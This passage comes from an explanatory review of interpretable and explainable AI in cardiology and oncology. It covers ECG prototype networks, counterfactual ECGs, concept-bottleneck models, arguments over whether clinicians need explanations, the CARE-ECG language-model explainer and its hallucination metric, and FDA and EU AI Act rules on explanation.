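Their tasks are also unusual, because cardiologists don't normally read age, sex or the risk of death from an ECG, so nobody can give the developer a list of the right features. SCAN linked a higher risk of death to wide QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves and missing P waves, which cardiologists already recognise as bad signs. The deep network's advantage may come partly from signs that cardiologists don't know.

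A simple model has a much better chance with a bundle branch block than with age or mortality. Cardiologists have published criteria for the block, and software can measure the width of the QRS complex and the shape of the waves in each lead. Those measurements are the meaningful variables that Rudin's premise requires. The results for age and mortality are good evidence against the premise for hidden conditions, but they provide little evidence about ordinary diagnoses.

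Rudin proposed that regulators could ban a black box from some high-stakes uses if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Given these results, the ban would not affect the mortality network. A milder proposal would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. That would be more useful here, since few ECG studies make that comparison.

### What evidence is there from oncology?

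Cancer researchers have less direct evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate. Gimeno and colleagues found their six methods about equally accurate, but all six were interpretable, so the comparison can't show whether a model that isn't interpretable would have been more accurate.

The later comparison of ODT with random forests is more useful because it tested a readable tree and black boxes on the same leukaemia patients. The models' average scores were almost identical. This supports Rudin's position on the kind of data where Rudin expects it to hold, but ODT's developers ran the comparison and did not include a deep network.

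*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* compared the Dice scores of studies that offered explanations with those of studies that didn't. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the tumour outline drawn by a model overlaps with the correct one. The average was 0.916 in six studies with explanations and 0.891 in 55 without (p = 0.498).

This is very weak evidence that explanations don't reduce accuracy. The studies used different patients, datasets and networks, and six is a very small group. When the reviewers adjusted for year, sample size and number of scan types, the estimated effect of explainability ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.10. The comparison also mixes two kinds of explanation. The review's table of methods lists a technique for seven studies, and six of those used SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. Researchers apply these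 after training, so they can't change a model's accuracy.

Reviewers nevertheless often treat the trade-off between performance and transparency as a fact. Rudin complained that all the recent reviews and commentaries on the subject implied it, and doubted that reviews of interpretability made sense, since what counts as interpretable changes with the application. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still introduce a "fundamental trade-off" between the two as background. However, they do separate models that are transparent by design from explanations added later, which Rudin had not seen any recent review do.

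### Prototype networks

Some designers try to keep a deep network's accuracy while making part of its reasoning readable. A *prototype network* compares each new case with examples from its training data and bases its prediction on the similarities. Rudin recommends this approach for images, and researchers have used it for breast cancer and brain tumours. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) describes an early ECG version, a heartbeat classifier reduced to 23 prototypes. Two cardiologists checked the results.

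*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to all 71 labels in PTB-XL. The network turns a recording into internal descriptions and measures how similar these are to each stored prototype. During training, the researchers replace each prototype with the closest match from a real ECG, so a doctor can look at it. A final layer adds up the similarities using learned weights. One branch handles rhythm, another the shape of individual waves, and a third the few diagnoses that affect the whole recording.

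ProtoECGNet had an average AUC of 0.913, slightly below the best black box's 0.925. This result favors Rudin's argument much more than the mortality results do, and it concerns diagnoses that cardiologists make in practice. The prototype branch did worse than its black-box counterpart on the rhythm labels (0.906 against 0.940) but better on the wave-shape labels (0.905 against 0.887).

A cardiologist and an internist rated how typical each prototype was of its diagnosis. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 out of 5 and the internist's 3.59. Sethi and colleagues left out any ECG that the two doctors thought had the wrong label, which probably raised the scores. The doctors saw no new patients and no predictions, so the ratings can't show whether the prototypes would help anyone make a diagnosis.

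Sethi and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design, which is true of the final step, where the network adds up those similarities. But a deep network calculates each similarity, and a doctor can't see how. In one example, the network matched a patient's ECG to a prototype of a heart attack with a score of 9.09. Sethi and colleagues write that it "appears" to have matched the raised ST segments, so they had to guess too. The network might instead have matched electrical hum, if both recordings contained it.

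In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) let a network find 1,000 recurring patterns, or prototypes, in unlabelled ECGs before assigning them to diagnoses. They tested it on six datasets, some covering structural heart disease and other conditions that aren't standard ECG diagnoses. With 14 prototypes per label, the network was less accurate on four of the six datasets than the same kind of network without a prototype layer, mostly by a modest amount.

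On the structural heart disease dataset, the gap closed with 83 prototypes per label, provided there were at least 8,000 training examples. That dataset has 12 labels, so the total rose from 168 prototypes to 996. Prototypes can therefore preserve accuracy even for conditions that are hard to see on an ECG, but a doctor would have far more prototypes to check.

Seven final-year medical students judged 91% of ProtoSSL's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66% for a prototype network trained directly on the labels. The directly trained network was nevertheless more accurate (0.900 against 0.881). The students saw only test cases that both networks had classified correctly, so the study can't show whether a poor match to a prototype would warn a doctor about a wrong prediction.

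### Counterfactual ECGs

Arends and colleagues found attribution maps unstable and suggested counterfactual explanations as one alternative. In 2025, Jang and colleagues introduced Generative Counterfactual ECG (GCX), which alters a patient's recording to produce a series of realistic ECGs in which the predicted risk gradually rises. Unlike a heatmap, the series can show whether the model responds to a higher or lower ST segment.

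*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* applied GCX to a model that detects weak heart pumping in patients with left bundle branch block. In a representative case, the R waves grew taller and the S waves shallower as the predicted risk rose. The model's scores also correlated with conventional ECG measurements.

The altered ECGs reveal something true about the model, because its score does change. But several waves change together, so the series doesn't show which change affected the score. The article's text emphasises the R and S waves, while the caption to the same figure emphasises longer QRS and QT intervals and a different T wave. A correlation across patients can't show this either, since a model's score can rise with QRS width even if the model never uses it. Researchers could test this by altering one wave at a time and recording the score.

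GCX also leaves the black box in place, so it doesn't answer Rudin's argument that counterfactuals generally aren't enough for high-stakes decisions. One of her reasons is that the smallest change that reverses a prediction may differ from person to person.

### Concept-based models

A *concept-bottleneck model* first predicts features that doctors have names for, then uses only those features to reach a diagnosis. Borra and colleagues include it among designs that build interpretability into cancer imaging. A hypothetical model for mammograms might score a mass 0.9 for an irregular margin and 0.2 for calcium deposits, then calculate a risk score of 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.1. A radiologist who saw that the margin was smooth could change the 0.9 to 0, and the risk score would fall to 0.4.

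Developers train a concept model on images that experts have labelled, so they can check how often it recognises an irregular margin. This is an advantage over DrugCell, whose units are named after biological processes but never learn from measurements of them. However, the route from the image to the concept is still a black box, and an output of 0.9 for "irregular margin" could reflect something else that tends to accompany irregular margins.

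The prostate and melanoma studies in which doctors benefited from explanations in clinical terms are encouraging, but they tested the doctors' decisions, not how the bottleneck affects the model's accuracy. Researchers would have to train the same network with and without the bottleneck on the same patients to measure how much it reduces accuracy.

How much a model loses by being interpretable in itself probably depends on how much of the answer doctors can already put into words. A model for atrial fibrillation could use "no distinct P waves" and "irregular intervals" as concepts and might lose very little. A model that predicts death within five years would be limited to the warning signs that cardiologists already know, and would lose anything else the deep network had found.

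## How much explanation is enough for clinical use?

Interpretable models can be less accurate than black boxes, and explanations added to black boxes can be wrong. Some philosophers and doctors therefore doubt that doctors need an explanation for each prediction if the model has passed good tests. Others think doctors can't responsibly act on advice without knowing the reasons for it. Still others think the amount of explanation should depend on the decision.

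### The case for relying on tests

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors already use some treatments because they work, even though nobody fully understands how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. London would likewise judge a model by how accurately and reliably it does a defined task.

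A convincing reason can also be wrong, and it may take a trial to show it. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more heart attack survivors died on drugs such as flecainide than on a placebo. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs because they expected that suppressing premature beats would prevent sudden deaths, reasoning that any cardiologist could follow.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanation methods can help developers examine how a model behaves in general, but not that they can reassure a doctor about one patient. The doctor has to guess what a highlighted region means, and tends to assume that the model used whatever a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather see models tested thoroughly on varied groups of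 patients.

But few models have been tested as well as aspirin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

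Lunde searched one trial registry and one database of papers, and may have missed some trials. Many of the other devices have presumably passed tests of accuracy on stored data, but such tests are much weaker evidence than London's argument requires. Unlike a pill's chemistry, a model's performance can also change between hospitals, because the recordings come from different machines.

Still, missing trials are a reason to run trials. A heatmap can't replace them, since it doesn't show whether patients live longer.

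### The case for giving doctors reasons

Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, give the example of a model that recommends chemotherapy for breast cancer without indicating whether the recommendation is based on the tumour's grade, stage or genes. The oncologist can accept or reject the advice, but can't supervise the model or vouch for its advice to the patient. Colliver and colleagues want AI tools to meet the same standards of justification as human experts.

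A UK survey included 475 people, 85% of whom had cancer or had survived it. When asked what would make AI in their care more acceptable, 84% chose an assurance that health professionals would stay involved, and 61% chose a clear explanation of how AI works. Among those who said they understood AI well, 93% were comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with 32% of those who said they didn't understand it at all.

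These answers support human oversight more than they support explaining each prediction. A leaflet on how AI works could satisfy the 61%. Comfort with AI may also lead to understanding, rather than the reverse, since people who like AI probably read more about it.

Gimeno and colleagues argued for readable models partly because they help patients give informed consent. Patients need to know the risks, the benefits and the other options. London's side could answer that a well-tested black box can supply most of this information. A patient considering chemotherapy, for example, mainly needs to know how likely it is to help and what the side effects are.

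*Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), by the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, gives a stronger version of the argument. Bjerring and Busch think doctor and patient should share information and weigh it together, which they can't do properly if the doctor doesn't know what a model took into account. For example, if a model recommends whichever drug gives the longest expected survival, a patient who cares more about spending the next few months at home might want a different drug, but would have to know what the model was optimising. The developer could disclose that aim without explaining any single prediction, so this is partly an argument for better documentation.

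The third argument is that if doctors have to answer for errors, it seems unfair to give them advice they can't examine. But the law could shift that responsibility. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If the groups succeed, doctors will need explanations less for their own protection, but patients will still want someone who can tell them what went wrong.

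### When does an explanation help a doctor catch errors?

The most important disagreement is about whether explanations let doctors check a model's advice. The experiments with clinicians were discouraging, and some arithmetic shows why such checking is difficult even in principle.

Suppose a model decides whether 100 patients have atrial fibrillation and gets 90 right. A doctor reverses the diagnosis whenever the model's explanation looks wrong, which happens for 5 of the 10 incorrect diagnoses and 9 of the 90 correct ones. The doctor would correct five errors but introduce nine new ones, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%, even though the explanation looks wrong five times as often when the diagnosis is incorrect.

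In general, reversing the suspicious predictions helps only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $w$ is the share of wrong predictions whose explanations look wrong, and $r$ is the share of right predictions whose explanations look wrong. At 90% accuracy, explanations have to look wrong more than nine times as often for errors as for correct predictions. At 97% accuracy, it is more than 32 times as often. Jin and colleagues found no heatmap method that met even their basic standard for what they called informative plausibility, which is the property needed here.

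A sensible doctor would reread the ECG before overruling the model. In the example, that means rereading 14 ECGs instead of 100, with a chance to catch half of the errors. So a fallible explanation can still be useful for prompting a second look, if the doctor has another way to settle the question. The ECG will usually settle whether a patient has atrial fibrillation, but a doctor who finds the explanation for a predicted five-year risk of death suspicious has nothing to reread that would settle whether the prediction is right.

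### Making the requirement depend on the decision

Bhardwaj and colleagues call explanation "inherently contextual", because a mathematically sound explanation may still be useless to a doctor who is short of time. Hasnain and colleagues similarly ask for more rigorous explanations of cancer models when they are used for treatment than when they are used for screening.

The FDA is considering a comparable approach to risk. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images (FDA, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes a framework based on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports the idea but wants changes to the details.

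The framework is about risk in general, but the same two questions help in deciding how much explanation is enough. A model might estimate a 97% probability that a patient has atrial fibrillation. If a nurse then repeats the ECG, a mistake wastes a few minutes, and the probability alone is probably enough. If a doctor prescribes a blood thinner, a mistake exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit, so someone should confirm the diagnosis first. If software orders the drug automatically, no doctor is there to read an explanation, and only testing beforehand can protect the patient.

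How much explanation is enough also depends on the user. A general practitioner who seldom reads ECGs might learn something from a note that the P waves are missing, but a cardiologist would already have noticed.

High stakes often come with little time, as in a suspected heart attack, so a requirement for explanation that rises with the stakes could be strictest when nobody has time to read the explanation. Defenders of testing would add that higher stakes call for better evidence, and that a more detailed explanation isn't evidence. Defenders of reasons might worry that developers will describe their own products as low-risk to avoid the work. It seems right that one rule can't suit every use, but that doesn't settle how much explanation a particular use requires.

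### Six levels for one prediction

Arends and colleagues, who tested 12 heatmap methods on ECG networks, also proposed a scale for the explanations themselves. It has six levels, numbered from 0 to 5. Most of their examples at the upper levels are about heart attacks, but the scale works for other diagnoses. Here is a hypothetical prediction of atrial fibrillation at each level:

| Level | Name | What the doctor receives |
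| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No explainability | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" |
| 1 | Localization | The same, with a heatmap over the place in lead V1 where a P wave would normally be |
| 2 | Feature modulation | "With a P wave added before each QRS complex and the beats evenly spaced, the probability falls to 15%" |
| 3 | Named features | "No distinct P waves; irregular intervals between beats" |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | "The atria are quivering instead of contracting together, so no P waves form and signals reach the ventricles at irregular times. This indicates atrial fibrillation." |
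| 5 | Expert-level explanation | "Atrial fibrillation, probably new. The ECG in March showed a normal rhythm, and the patient has had palpitations for two days. Frequent premature beats could also cause an irregular pulse, but P waves would be visible between them. Assess the risk of stroke." |

Heatmaps are at level 1 because they show only a location. Arends and colleagues add that heatmaps show each part of the ECG as if it contributed separately, whereas cardiologists often need to consider several parts together. For example, a raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3 can be harmless, but it suggests a heart attack if other leads show the opposite change. Arends and colleagues think counterfactual ECGs and prototype networks could reach levels 2 and 3.

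The scale helps show how little a doctor can learn from a heatmap. It also makes some vague claims easier to assess, such as "our model is explainable", which could refer to any level from 1 up.

But the scale ranks explanations by their content, and a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. Level 2 has an advantage here because someone has to run the model on an altered ECG to find out how the probability changes. At level 3, a person or a second program has to name whatever the model responded to, and the name may be wrong. The physiology at level 4 is true of atrial fibrillation in general, so it would still be true if the model had relied on electrical hum from one clinic's machine.

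One clear benefit of higher levels of explanation is that clinicians can check them more easily. A cardiologist can look at the ECG and see whether "no distinct P waves" is true, which is harder to do with a heatmap. This check tests whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its output.

### Written explanations from language models

Large language models make this problem much worse because they can write a level 5 explanation for almost anything. *CARE-ECG* (Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a system can get the diagnosis right but justify it with findings that aren't on the ECG. It can also diagnose a heart attack in a patient with a harmless condition that looks similar, and invent the confirming sign, a lowered ST segment in the opposite leads.

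Their system, CARE-ECG, tries to prevent this in several steps:

1. A neural network compresses the ECG into a list of hidden factors and sorts each factor into bins such as low, middle and high.
2. A network of probabilities links the factors to diagnoses, and calculates how likely each diagnosis is.
3. The system searches for the smallest change to a factor that would alter the diagnosis.
4. It retrieves relevant passages from guidelines and textbooks.
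5. A language model writes the explanation, using the factors and the retrieved facts.
6. A final check scores the text, and if the score is bad, the language model writes a new version from the retrieved facts alone.

With GPT-4 as the language model, CARE-ECG correctly answered 84% of a set of expert questions about ECGs, compared with 76% for the best of three rival systems. Its hallucination rate, meant to measure invented claims, was 0.05, against 0.10.

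The accuracy result is encouraging, but the hallucination rate is a poor measure of invention. The only formula that Khatibi and colleagues give for it amounts to

$$\text{HR} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of retrieved facts that appear in the explanation}}{\text{number of retrieved facts}}$$

The formula penalises explanations for omitting retrieved facts but not for adding false findings, which is the danger. Suppose the system retrieves four facts about heart attacks. An explanation that repeats all four and adds a lowered ST segment that isn't on the ECG scores 0, which is perfect. An explanation that is entirely true but uses only one of the four scores 0.75, which is bad enough to trigger the rewrite.

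Adding the check in step 6 lowered the reported rate from 0.08 to 0.05, but the check also uses this score, so the system was partly correcting its text to suit the measure.

Another of their scores, which is closer to faithfulness, measures whether the explanation mentions the factors that mattered most in the system's own probability network. CARE-ECG scored 0.96, an advantage over a language model that makes up an explanation afterwards. However, Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge that the factors may not match standard measurements such as the QT interval, and may mix the shape of the waves with noise or the placement of the leads. The explanation could therefore name the right factor but describe it wrongly. It's also unclear what the score means for the three rivals, which don't have such a network.

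None of these faithfulness scores compares the written explanation with the ECG. The retrieved facts come from general medical texts, so checking an explanation against them is similar to the literature checks that Salih's group found in many heart studies. Khatibi and colleagues plan to add programs that measure the ST segment and the intervals directly, and to have clinicians grade the evidence. Those tests would catch an invented ST change but wouldn't show what the neural network in step 1 had responded to.

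CARE-ECG therefore ranks high on the scale, although its faithfulness is still mostly untested. A prediction of "97%" with no explanation ranks at the bottom, but it can't mislead anyone about the reasons behind it.

### Three layers of evidence

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead ask what researchers have shown about a model and its explanations. They want evidence of the model's performance, the explanations' faithfulness to the model, and the effect on doctors' decisions.

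The heatmap experiments in Utrecht covered the first two. CARE-ECG has evidence of performance and a little evidence of faithfulness, but no doctor used it to make a decision. The two standards can therefore rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A level 1 heatmap ranks ahead of a fluent report for evidence, which matters more for a hospital deciding what to install, but far behind it for content.

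Bhardwaj and colleagues propose randomised comparisons of predictions with and without explanations to measure the effect on decisions. Researchers would record accuracy, how well clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often clinicians overrule the AI's errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues would also like hospitals to compare the two versions in routine work, to see whether the explanations change whom doctors admit, test or treat. They think journals should make authors state whether an explanation has passed technical tests or has been shown to improve decisions.

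Some models may not need all three. A model that gives only a number has no explanation to test for faithfulness. If a large trial showed that doctors made better decisions with a certain heatmap, London could reasonably ask why its faithfulness still mattered. One answer is that the trial covers only the hospitals that took part. An unfaithful heatmap may have helped there by luck or by making doctors look more carefully, and it won't help doctors notice problems when the model is used with a new kind of recording machine.

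### Do US regulators require an explanation?

Articles about medical AI often give regulation as a reason to make models interpretable. In the United States, the rule that comes closest to requiring interpretability is a condition models must meet to avoid being regulated as medical devices.

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it reissued on 29 January. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

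1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

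A model that reads ECGs is a device however well its developers explain it, even though the fourth criterion sounds like a demand for interpretability. An ECG waveform counts as a pattern, so the model fails the first criterion. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, the same applies to software that analyses genetic sequences to find mutations or work out what they mean for the patient.

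The examples show where the FDA draws the line for heart software:

| Software | How the FDA treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Detects irregular rhythms from an ECG waveform | A device, because it analyses a pattern |
| Takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a report and ranks the treatment options | Meets the third criterion, and is exempt if it meets the others |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
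| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | A device, because the decision is urgent |
| Uses ST changes in written ECG reports, with blood tests, to find possible heart attacks | A device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent |

The FDA regulates decision support software for emergencies as a device, however clear the explanation is. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that people rely too much on automated suggestions, and do so more when they have no time to consider anything else. The FDA therefore doesn't accept that a doctor in an emergency can independently review the software's reasons.

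A readable cancer model isn't automatically exempt either. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists approved lung cancer drugs after a doctor enters the result of an authorised test for EGFR gene mutations. MOM's leukaemia tree is just as easy to follow, but it would probably be a device because it picks a single drug, which for many patients isn't an approved treatment for their disease.

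For software to meet the fourth criterion for exemption, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. The FDA doesn't ask for a heatmap. It says that understanding how the logic applied to that patient will help, but London would also want most of the recommended information. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

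The closest thing to a rule on explanations for software that is a medical device is *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts. The principles describe good practice and are not legally binding. They say that sharing a model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, is valuable when that information is "available and easily understood". How much to share depends on the device's risks and its users' needs. A developer whose network has no logic that anyone can state could follow the principles by reporting its performance, known biases and gaps in the training data. A heatmap might count as a partial account of the logic, but one that misrepresents how the model reached its output would make it harder for people to assess that output critically, which is what the principles are meant to help them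 do.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union goes further, although less far than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. Three articles of its AI Act matter here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | The provider, usually the developer | A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and limits |
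| 14 | Mainly the provider, through the design | People must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to over-reliance, interpreting the output and overruling it |
| 86 | The deployer, such as a hospital or public body | People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of them |

Under the EU AI Act, AI medical devices are generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. During negotiations over the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, one proposal would have moved medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final text did not move them, but postponed their duties from 2 August 2027 to 2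 August 2028. So as of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 don't yet bind the developer of an ECG classifier.

Neither article requires a model to be interpretable in itself, and neither mentions heatmaps. Article 13 requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", so a black box with thorough instructions could comply. A developer could offer a heatmap as a tool for interpreting the output under Article 14. But that article also requires that users can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. A heatmap that makes wrong predictions more convincing would undermine this requirement, even if it helped the developer appear to meet the one on interpretation.

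Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which is separate from the list that includes medical devices. Annex III includes systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare, set prices for health insurance or triage emergency patients. An ordinary ECG classifier isn't on it, but if a hospital used the same model to decide which emergency patients to see first, Article 86 could apply.

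The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. A heatmap would not be enough, because it doesn't show how the hospital used the prediction and most patients couldn't read it. A letter could do better without any attribution method if it stated that the software rated the ECG as low-risk, a nurse accepted the rating, and the patient therefore waited three hours.

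AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that Article 86 applies only where EU data protection law doesn't give the person a right to an explanation. The data protection right applies to fully automated decisions, so it usually won't cover a diagnosis that a doctor has genuinely reviewed.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus moved the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it's less clear whether that delay extends to the patient's right to ask under Article 86.
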